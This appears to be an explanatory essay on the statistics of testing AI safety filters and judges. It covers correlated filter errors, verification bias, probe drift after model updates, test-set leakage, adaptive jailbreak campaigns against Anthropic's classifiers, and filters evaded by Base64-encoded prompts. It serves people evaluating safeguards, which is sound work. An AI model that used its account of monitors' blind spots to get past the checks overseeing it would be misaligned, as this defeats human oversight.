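A judge that wrongly reports violations in 1% of clean trials should report about ten in 1,000 clean trials. If it reports none, the formula gives a violation rate of −1.3%, which is impossible. The judge is most likely behaving differently on these trials than it did during calibration.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative estimates to zero. Its judge decides whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar. The judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others (3.2%). If it labels 3.2% of pairs or fewer as similar, the corrected estimate is zero. A reader who sees a corrected rate of zero should therefore ask for the uncorrected count.

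A poor judge can make the correction useless. The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 is zero for a judge that guesses at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the denominator is 0.1, and any error in the reported rate grows tenfold. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires a judge of failures to flag real failures more often than it flags successes.

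Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a judge that failed this condition. Their company, Lumivate, runs an assistant that takes food and drink orders, and they tested it with randomly generated conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch. Human reviewers read the same conversations and confirmed 23 distinct defects.

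The language model that graded the conversations had flagged many such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But the software's pass/fail check never used its grades. The check failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so adding more conversations would never have revealed the other defects.

A tester can't correct that zero to get a useful upper limit on the true defect rate. The correction requires dividing by the check's lowest plausible sensitivity, which is zero because the check caught none of 23 defects. The true rate could therefore be anything up to 100%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the check catches at most 13% of such defects. They also give a catch rate of at most 3.7%, based on 0 of 100 conversations, but that figure limits only how often the check flags anything, because some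 of the conversations may have had no defect.

This evidence comes from one product, and human reviewers make mistakes too. In another batch, the reviewers flagged 147 possible issues, and a second round of review confirmed 85.

### When filter and judge fail together

The correction also assumes that the judge detects the same share of violations in the filtered system as it did during calibration. But the only violations left in the filtered system are those the filter missed, and these may be unusually hard to recognize.

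Suppose a filter misses 50 of 1,000 unsafe requests, the chat model answers all 50, and the judge catches 80% of harmful answers in general. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, it flags about 40 violations. If the judge and the filter are the same model with the same instructions, reading the same text, the judge approves everything the filter approved and flags none. The system appears to have zero violations at any miss rate. Multiplying the bound by 1.25 to correct for 80% sensitivity doesn't help, because the judge's sensitivity on the filter's misses is zero.

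Two different models can make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data. Votes by three language models, including Qwen3.5-Plus, set most of the labels in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, and the filters tested included three sizes of Qwen3Guard, from the same developer. If Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3Guard share mistakes, the benchmark would undercount Qwen3Guard's misses. The effect can't have been overwhelming, since the other two labelling models could outvote Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3Guard did not come first in any of the three main comparisons.

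Testers can reduce the problem by giving the judge information the filter doesn't have. At the electrical panel, an observer can check which switch moved, regardless of where the filter calculated the tool to be. For a chat model, the tester can have people label a sample of the unsafe cases the filter let through, and measure the judge's sensitivity on those. Reusing a calibration for a new chat model also requires care because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, it assumes the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next.

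### Cases that nobody reviews

Many companies review only the cases their filter flags. This leads to verification bias, because every miss is among the cases nobody checks.

The service in the earlier example receives 1,000 harmful requests among its 1,000,000 a day. If its filter catches 990 of them and wrongly flags 500 harmless requests, reviewers see 1,490 flagged requests and can work out that about a third were false alarms. But they see only the harmful requests that the filter caught, so the miss rate in their records appears to be zero. It would also appear to be zero if the filter had caught only 100 of the 1,000.

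Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged requests removes the bias but requires a very large sample. Only ten of the 998,510 unflagged requests are harmful, so a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 97% of the time. Finding none would put the upper bound at 0.1% of unflagged requests, or nearly 1,000 a day, which is compatible with a miss rate of about 50%. Testers learn more from the same effort if they insert requests they know to be harmful, or if they review more of the requests that scored just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The second method still needs some checks at low scores, because a filter that gives confident scores makes its worst mistakes there.

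Claims about weapons scanners have a similar gap. Evolv Technologies markets its scanners as using artificial intelligence to detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings, but the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2024 that the company lacked adequate support for such claims. According to StateScoop's account of the complaint, a school's scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone used it to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a false-alarm rate of 50%. If that rate means the scanner flags half of all students without weapons, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 students every morning.

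According to the FTC's account in GovTech, the scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to detect more knives, and acknowledged that it would still miss some and cause more false alarms.

These incidents can't provide a miss rate, because nobody knows how many knives people carried through the scanners. People learned of the knife in October 2022 because of the stabbing, but a knife that gets past the scanner and stays in a bag leaves no record. To measure the rate, a tester would have to carry known weapons through the scanner at the school's own setting and count how many set off the alarm.

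The FTC (2024) asked a court for an order that Evolv had already signed. The order would ban Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons with artificial intelligence and let certain schools cancel their contracts. The case ended in a settlement, so it doesn't establish how often Evolv's scanners fail.

### Two filters in a row

Developers often add another filter to catch what the first one misses. If each filter misses 5% of unsafe cases and their errors are independent, both miss the same case 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the joint miss rate is still 5%, and the extra filter adds nothing. In general,

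joint miss rate = miss rate of filter A × share of A's misses that filter B also misses

For two filters with 5% miss rates, the joint miss rate is 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Even a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint miss rate of 1.2%, almost five times the rate for independent errors.

The filters' errors are correlated whenever some cases are hard for both. Suppose 5% of harmful requests arrive in a simple code. Each filter misses 81% of the coded requests and 1% of the rest, so each has an overall miss rate of 5%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both filters miss about 66% of the coded requests, and the joint miss rate is 3.3%.

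Wu and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in two filters, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and PolyGuard-8B (which is unrelated to the benchmark of nearly the same name). They were the best two of 18 at judging the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, with F1 scores of 84% and 83%. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. When the original prompts were in a code such as Base64, the scores fell to 39% and 15%. These scores don't show whether both filters missed the same items, so a developer who wants to claim a joint miss rate has to run both on the same unsafe cases and count the ones that pass both. Supporting a claim that this rate is below 0.25% takes 1,197 independent unsafe cases with no joint miss.

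If either filter can block a request, their false alarms accumulate. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag between 1% and 2%.

COGNIT-Guard also contains two models, but multiplying their miss rates would be wrong. Only one of them decides each case, so a confident mistake by the fast model never reaches the larger one. At the setting Chen chose for deployment, the fast model decided 123 of the 130 prompts in the live test.

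### After an update to the model underneath

A filter's error rates can change even when nobody changes the filter. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* using probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or its threshold.

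The largest rise in false alarms came with the switch from the original Mistral-7B model to the version trained to follow instructions. The largest fall in detection came with the update of that second model from version 0.1 to 0.2. These two results come from different public collections of labelled prompts.

| | Original to instruction-following | Version 0.1 to version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.01% → 15.12% | about 1% → below 0.1% |
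| Harmful prompts missed | 60% → 21% | 26% → 64% |
| AUROC | 0.917 → 0.911 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It hardly changed in either case, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. An update that adds the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but pushes many more prompts over a fixed threshold. In the bell-curve example, adding 1.29 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.04. False alarms rise from 1% to 15% and misses fall from 63% to 17%, much as they did in the first Mistral update.

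The version 0.2 update is more dangerous because users are less likely to notice it. They complain when a filter suddenly refuses 15% of harmless requests, but a filter that flags almost nothing looks like an improvement to them. For a service that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, this update would have raised the number that get past the probe from about 260 to about 635.

Shire and Kim examined 18 combinations of update and prompt collection, in two phases of nine. False alarms at least doubled in ten combinations, fell by at least half in one, and changed less than that in the other seven. Eight of the ten large increases came in the first phase, where every update started from an original model without instruction training. In the second phase, all but one started from a model that already had such training, but the prompt format also differed, so the type of update may not explain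 the difference. Shire and Kim built the probes themselves and make no claim about any product. A filter that checks only the prompt would give the same results after such an update, but one that also checks the model's replies would have to classify new kinds of reply.

They also compared ways to detect the damage, repeating the measurement at different layers of the models. A rule based on AUROC found only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Another method was to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many the probe flagged. This found 93.6% of those cases and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others.

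Resetting the threshold on the same stored prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine combinations of the first phase, but it did not always restore detection. After the first Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold missed 65% of harmful prompts, up from 60% before the update. On another prompt collection, its miss rate rose from 29% to 37%. A developer who wants to quote a miss rate after an update has to rerun the labelled harmful prompts.

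## Held-out and adversarial test sets

Chen's filter had a miss rate of 1.63% on one collection of prompts and 76% on another. Testing it on more prompts from the first collection would not have revealed the higher rate.

Suppose a delivery robot's safety filter fails whenever there is a glass door in the robot's path, and never otherwise. Glass doors appear in one of every 10,000 test runs, but in 30% of runs at a customer's offices. A test of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of including no glass doors. In that case, the tester truthfully reports zero violations and an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, while the customer sees a violation in 30% of runs. As Kaur points out, the cases on which a system fails can make up almost none of the test and almost all of the use. A clean test by itself therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

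To apply a bound from the test to real use, the tester needs an assumption about how the two are related. If no kind of case is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test. With c = 5, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. For the glass doors, c is 3,000, so the bound becomes 300% and rules out no failure rate.

The text around a request can also differ between test and use. Many chat services retrieve documents and add them to the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that for filters that read the prompt, such documents changed the verdict in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the filter. On average, 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Filters that read the model's answer changed their verdict in 5% to 15% of cases. A developer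 who tests a filter only on bare questions and then installs it in such a service has not measured its miss rate there.

### Benchmarks and real users

Kaur compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity by the words two prompts share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the user queries.

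A ratio of a little over three is not surprising, because items collected on a single theme will resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. The more informative result is that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries. A filter that passes both has therefore passed two narrow tests, which is little evidence of how it will perform in use.

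Kaur notes that the comparison is limited because a benchmark of harmful requests could differ greatly from ordinary traffic but closely resemble attack traffic, as its designers intend. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to check this, and Kaur knows of no public one.

### How a test set stops being held out

A test set is held out only if nobody used its cases to build, train or tune the filter. Public test sets may not meet this condition because their prompts circulate on the web, and a developer who starts from an existing language model may not know what that model was trained on.

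The more test cases leak into the training data, the more the reported miss rate can understate the true one. Chen's filter caught all 28 of the unsafe test prompts that also appeared in its training data. Leaving them in would have lowered the reported miss rate only from 1.63% to 1.51%, because they made up 7% of the unsafe prompts. If half of the unsafe prompts in a test are copies that the filter has memorized, the reported miss rate is half the true one.

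Tuning on the reported test set is another kind of leak. A designer can lower a filter's threshold until it flags every unsafe case in the test, which guarantees a report of zero misses. If the threshold is the only setting the designer fitted and the n unsafe cases are a random sample, the harm is limited. The miss rate on new unsafe cases then averages 1/(n + 1), and the rule of three still gives a valid bound. The bound fails when the designer also chooses among several filters. With 20 candidates, a safe correction divides the 5% chance of error among all of them, which raises the bound for zero misses from about 3/n to about 6/n.

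Both kinds of choice occur in Anthropic's work. *Constitutional Classifiers* chose its thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in a collection of jailbreaks, subject to limits on false alarms, and describes its held-out attempts as a subset of that collection. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers using weights they picked on the test set. The effect is probably small in both cases, because two thresholds are too few to overfit thousands of attempts, and equal weights worked almost as well as the chosen ones for the best pair.

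Training a filter on its test failures can make the same test misleading. Suppose a filter misses 10 of 1,000 unsafe cases, and the developer trains it on those ten and repeats the test. It now misses none, and the rule of three seems to give an upper bound of 0.3% on its miss rate. But if the filter has learned only those ten cases, it still misses about 1% of new ones. The second run shows that the repair worked on the known failures, but the developer needs fresh cases to estimate the miss rate on new ones.

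### One filter on old and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filters on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were written for the study. A correct filter would refuse 935 of the prompts and allow the other 510. Young gave each prompt to each filter once and used a program to sort the outputs into refusals and approvals.

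Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. Its accuracy on the new prompts was 33.8%. In the discussion, Young compares these two figures, but the 85.3% covers all 1,445 prompts, including the new ones. Accuracy on the public prompts alone was 91.0%, so it was 57 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

The public group also contained most of the harmless prompts, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful. Young's figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the mix of prompts doesn't explain the fall.

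Young suspects that the filter's training data contained some of the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in style, and the margin of error on them is about 8 percentage points either way. Some of the fall may also reflect disagreement about the specification. One new prompt Young shows is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information. Many developers would want a chat model to answer it. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but annotators who share a rule can agree on a label that a filter's developer would reject.

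All ten filters did worse on the new prompts. Young argues that the size of the drop should matter more than overall accuracy, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (56.2% to 49.7%) and LlamaGuard-3-1B (60.9% to 51.0%) may be better choices where new attacks are likely. That advice is doubtful because these two filters wrongly flagged 34% and 36% of the harmless prompts, more than any others in the study. False alarms barely lower scores on the new set, where a filter that flagged everything would score 93%. A buyer should look at the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on new cases, because a filter that is equally poor on old and new prompts shows no drop.

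Performance does not always fall sharply on unseen data. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that classifiers built on small, older language models did well on its test data and on unseen collections, where they beat some defences that need much more computing power.

### Splitting by attack family, source and date

A random split puts near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets, so the filter is tested on attacks like those it was trained on. A sound split groups the cases into families, each built on one technique, and puts every family entirely in one set. *Constitutional Classifiers* did this with a set of 5,681 attempts, whose techniques and changes of wording were not used to generate the training data. The guarded model gave a harmful answer to fewer than 5% of the attempts, compared with 86% for the same model without classifiers.

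The tester should also separate cases by source, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts had not been used in training. Finally, the tester should use only cases written after the developer had fixed the filter and its threshold. Many public collections can't meet this condition. For example, 500 of Young's prompts came from one such collection and were gathered in 2022 and 2023.

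Testers should then report the results for each family separately. Suppose a test has ten families of 100 cases each, and a filter misses 30 cases in one family and none in the others. Its overall miss rate is 3%, but its miss rate for anyone who uses that one technique is 30%. The number of families also limits what the tester can say about new ones. Even if a filter handled all ten families, and those ten were a random sample of all possible families, up to 26% of families could still defeat it, however many cases the test included from each.

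### A vendor's "100% effective" filter

Rapidflare sells AI agents that answer technical questions for electronics companies. Its *How We Built a 100% Effective Multi-Layer Safety Filter* bases its claim on 940 queries from ToxiGen, a public collection of statements about demographic groups. The filter blocked 926. The other 14 reached the agent, which gave no substantive reply because it found nothing relevant in the customer's product documents.

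With no failures in 940 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.32%, or about one in 314. That would not support a claim of "100%" even if the trials were ideal. For the filter without the agent behind it, the failure rate is 14 in 940, or 1.5%, and the upper bound is about 2.3%.

Rapidflare's definition of success matters more than either bound. It counted a query as correctly handled if the system blocked it or declined to engage, even if the query was merely off-topic. For example, the filter blocked a remark about not liking salsa music, and the 14 statements that got through included one saying that most Muslims are peaceful. A much simpler filter that checked only whether a message was about electronics would probably also have scored 100%, even though it couldn't recognize hate speech. Rapidflare doesn't report how many of the 940 statements were hateful, so nobody can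 calculate what share of the hateful ones the filter missed.

The test also left out the hardest cases for this system. The agent's restriction to a narrow subject stopped the last 14 queries, but it would not stop a harmful request about electronics. Rapidflare lists attempts to override the agent's instructions among the threats the filter should stop, but ToxiGen's statements include no such attempts. The company reports a "near-zero" false-alarm rate but gives no count.

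The filter also lets a query through whenever the safety check itself fails, for instance because of a network error. Rapidflare chose this so that a fault would never block legitimate users. If the check fails on one call in 1,000, one query in 1,000 goes unfiltered, whatever the classifier's miss rate.

### When users adapt

A fixed test uses the same prompts whatever the filter does, while a person who wants a forbidden answer can revise the prompt after a refusal and try again. Suppose a filter misses one attempt in 10,000. A fixed test of 1,000 prompts will show no failures 90% of the time. Someone who makes 30,000 random attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and someone who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer attempts. If the successful prompt works again, the average miss rate no longer reflects how often that person, or anyone they share it with, can get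 past the filter.

Random sampling works well for accidental failures but understates failures caused by people who are looking for them. Independent testers have overturned reported near-zero failure rates by adapting their attempts to the published defences. Cunningham and colleagues assume that no defence is perfectly robust.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has tested successive versions of its classifiers with people who could adapt their attacks. In each test, participants tried to get answers to a fixed list of harmful questions, and the main result was whether anyone found a universal jailbreak.

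| Test | Effort | What counted as universal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited programme | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | One attack that answers all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | None in 113 reports |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One attack that draws detailed answers to all eight questions | Four participants passed every level, one with a universal attack |
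| Later production version | 198,000 attempts, about 1,736 hours | One attack that answers all eight questions in at least half the detail | None, but one high-risk vulnerability |

Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants for the invited programme and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. The estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic's headline figure is "over 3,000 hours".

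The filter behind this programme's zero refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could accept in a product. The zero also excludes nine reports that contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, because they didn't count as universal jailbreaks. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that a partial jailbreak would also have shown worrying gaps in the protection. Later tests partly met this objection by also counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which don't have to produce answers to every question.

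One report appeared at first to be universal. *Constitutional Classifiers* attributes it to an error in the software around the classifier, which kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged the text. It is fair to leave this report out of a zero-violation claim about the classifier alone, but the report counts against a claim about the whole filtered system, because harmful text reached a user while the filter was running.

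If each active participant's whole campaign counts as one trial, zero successes among 183 gives an upper bound of 1.6%. The public demonstration tested a newer version with questions about chemical weapons. One universal jailbreak among its 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%, which is well below that bound and so doesn't contradict the earlier result.

According to Anthropic's account of the demonstration, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. If Anthropic had planned a five-day test, it would have reported no complete breaks of the same system. Anthropic announced prizes on the third day, so participants may have put more effort into later attempts.

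Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could fix weaknesses in a live product as it found them. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker may have more than a week.

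*Constitutional Classifiers* had also concluded that the newer classifiers seemed to protect against universal jailbreaks, because no single change of wording in its automated test drew answers to all ten questions. Participants in the demonstration, who could combine and refine their attempts, found a universal jailbreak within a week.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the later production version and states, with suitable caution, that nobody has "yet" found a universal jailbreak. People attacking it found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any version, but with so few events, that ranking is weak evidence. If the new version were as vulnerable as the two-stage version before it, which had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, the chance of finding no more than one would still be about 48%. Even for the much weaker system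 that Anthropic tested first in that series, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, the chance would be about 12%. These calculations make the simplifying assumption that all queries are equally likely to succeed.

Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions between versions, gave participants test questions with the grading criteria, and raised the rewards for universal attacks. These changes probably made the later tests harder to pass, but they also mean the rates are not strictly comparable.

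### The positive control

A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only if the same search finds failures in a system known to have them. Experimenters call this check a positive control. Without one, a clean result may mean only that the testers were unskilled or that their grader was broken.

Kaur measures the evidence from one clean campaign, its discrimination, by converting the likelihood ratio to bits:

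κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

Here q₁ is the chance that one campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ is the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. Each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

For Kaur's invented campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, κ is 3.17 bits, and a reader who began with even odds would give the system a 10% chance of being unsafe after a clean result. With q₀ = 0.85, κ is only 0.58 bits, and the chance falls to 40%. Five clean campaigns of this second kind provide 2.92 bits, less than one campaign with q₀ = 0.1. A reader who is told only the success rate against unsafe systems can't tell the two kinds of campaign apart, because that rate is 90% in both.

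Testers have to estimate both q₀ and q₁. If a campaign finds a failure in all ten of its runs against a control system, q₁ could still be as low as 74%. With q₀ = 0.1, a clean campaign would then provide about 1.8 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone accepts as safe enough. When no estimate is available, Kaur recommends using an upper limit for q₀, which makes the stated evidence conservative.

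The choice of control matters too. Testing a model with no filter shows whether the questions and the grader work, but not whether the testers can get past a filter. It can also correct a misleading block rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* took a random sample of the prompts that people had used in the invited programme and ran them on several systems. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and no filter, perhaps because many participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Against the model with both classifiers, 0.5% succeeded. The safeguards therefore stopped about 97% of the prompts that could work at all, rather than the 99.5% that the second result alone would suggest.

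An older filter with known weaknesses is a better control for human testers. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people found four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system in 695,000 queries, which shows that this kind of programme can find them. At that rate, the production version's test of 198,000 queries would find none about 32% of the time, so its q₁ is about 0.68. Even if an acceptable system would never fail such a test, the clean result provides about 1.6 bits of evidence, and a reader who started at even odds would still give a 24% chance that the new version is as easy to break as the old one. The later programme had better rewards and instructions, which may have made it more effective than this estimate assumes. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the new programme against the old system.

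## Estimating failure rates too small for random testing

For some systems, nobody can run enough failure-free trials to support a useful claim. In 2013, US drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

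The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars kill people at a rate 20% below that of human drivers, it takes about 5 billion miles, with roughly 43 deaths, to show that they are safer.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the same argument about software in 1993. A common target for the most critical aircraft functions is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting a claim to meet that target by testing takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 machines running at once. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues write that almost 30 years after the first papers on the problem, it is still unclear how to combine test results with other evidence in a principled way.

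Lorenzo Strigini, one of the researchers behind that study, accepts RAND's conclusion provided that neither the car nor its use changes and accident-free driving is the only evidence. He says this in a message that Derek Jones quotes in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025).

### Starting from a cautious belief

A Beta prior requires an opinion on every possible failure rate, and engineers rarely know that much. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less information. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to driverless cars. The analyst states an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and a confidence θ that the car already meets it. They also state the lowest failure rate any car could achieve, which is above zero because tyres and engines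 sometimes fail.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The analyst uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. After a clean test, this worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the claimed limit p. After n clean miles, the odds that the claim is true are then

θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which gives

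n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues calculated the miles needed to claim human-level safety for θ = 10% and θ = 90%. The other two rows follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The method requires less testing than RAND's 275 million miles only if the tester starts out at least about 50% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. At 95%, no driving is necessary, because the tester is already sure enough that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. At 90%, the method saves 206 million miles, but evidence gathered elsewhere has to replace them.

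Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for it in simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor that stops the car. If these contain no machine learning, engineers can verify them by conventional methods. To estimate θ, an analyst could ask what share of similar subsystems, after similar verification, turned out to be free of safety faults over long use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars.

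The method is already practical for more modest claims. If a developer aims for one failure in 10,000 trials, is 90% confident of having achieved it, and wants to claim one in 1,000, the formula requires about 830 clean trials instead of 2,995. But no number of clean trials will support a claim stricter than the goal, because the developer's stated belief provides no reason to favour any rate below it.

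The method loses this saving after one failure. With one death and θ = 90%, it requires about 1.56 billion miles for the human-level claim, while the ordinary bound for one failure requires 435 million. The worst prior now puts a good car at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10^15 miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is bad. With a floor of one in 10^12, the requirement falls to about 920 million miles. A developer should choose one method before the test, as with the tolerance for failures.

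### Importance sampling

A tester who knows roughly where failures occur can use importance sampling, which tests those conditions more often and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

A warehouse robot's safety filter fails in 2% of runs on wet floors and never on dry ones. Floors are wet in 0.1% of runs, so the overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.002%. A tester who does 2,000 random runs has about a 96% chance of seeing no failures.

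Instead, the tester does half of the 2,000 runs on wet floors and draws the other half at random from ordinary use. Each run then gets a weight, its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test:

w = probability in use/probability in test

A wet floor is about 500 times as common in the test as in use, so a run on a wet floor has a weight of about 0.002. A dry floor is half as common in the test as in use, so a run on a dry floor has a weight of 2.

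| Floor | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Failures | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Dry | 99.9% | 50% | 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Finally, the tester adds up the weighted failures and divides by the total number of runs. The result is 0.04/2,000, or 0.002%, which matches the true rate. With 20 failures, the standard error is about a fifth of the estimate. A random test would need about a million runs to produce 20 failures.

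The correction works only if the test can produce every kind of failure that can happen in use. Suppose the filter also fails in one of every 1,000 dry runs because low sun blinds the camera. The true rate is then about 0.1%. A tester who runs the robot only on wet floors will still estimate 0.002%, which is 50 times too low, and more of these runs will make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

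Doing half the runs under ordinary conditions helps but doesn't remove the problem. There is still a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 dry runs fails, in which case the estimate is again 0.002%. If one does fail, its weight of 2 adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. A fiftyfold jump from a single run should warn the tester that the sampling focused on the wrong conditions.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

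The tester in this example saw 20 failures in 2,000 runs, or 1%, which is 500 times the failure rate in use. Without the weights, that 1% would measure the tester's skill at provoking failures. The same is true of the success counts from most red-teaming, in which people or programs look for inputs that break a system. A developer can't tell from such a count how often the system will fail in use.

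Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that searching for failures by optimizing inputs can mislead. The search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and it can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching them.

A search can still show a tester where to sample. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a three-step workflow (find, target and certify) for autonomous ships, drones and robots in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The workflow comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a 2026 paper by Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and DNV.

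The tester starts with a set of conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe. To find failures within that set, the tester fits a statistical model to the simulation results so far and uses it to choose the next test. Most tests use conditions where the statistical model's prediction of whether the system will fail is least certain, and some use random conditions in case the model is missing something.

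The tester then draws a share α of the test cases from the region where failures seem likely, and the rest from ordinary operation. This caps every weight at 1/(1 − α). In the warehouse, α was one half and the largest weight was 2.

The last step turns the weighted results into an upper bound. Clopper-Pearson doesn't apply, because a weighted failure no longer counts as exactly one. Dietrich and colleagues use

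upper bound = Z + √(2V × ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where Z is the weighted average, V the variance of the weighted results, N the number of runs and 1 − β the confidence.

For the warehouse robot at 95% confidence, the first two terms add up to about 0.003%, but the last one is 0.86%. Two thousand random runs without a failure would have given a bound of 0.15%, so this bound is nearly six times worse, even though the estimate was far better than random testing could provide. The bound is worse because it must cover failures that nobody has found yet, including any on dry floors, and the tester did only half of the runs under ordinary conditions. The last term is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so the method is worthwhile only in long tests, which in practice means simulations.

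Dietrich and colleagues tried it on two simulated systems. In the first, a car had to brake behind another car. The supposedly safe set was based on hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3 and crashed in about 0.85% of cases. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly tenfold, whereas random sampling would shrink it only about threefold.

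The second system was a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random sampling and a true rate of about 1.37%. The region the tester had learned missed some of the drone's failures, but the bound could still account for them because α was only 0.15, so 85% of the runs came from ordinary conditions.

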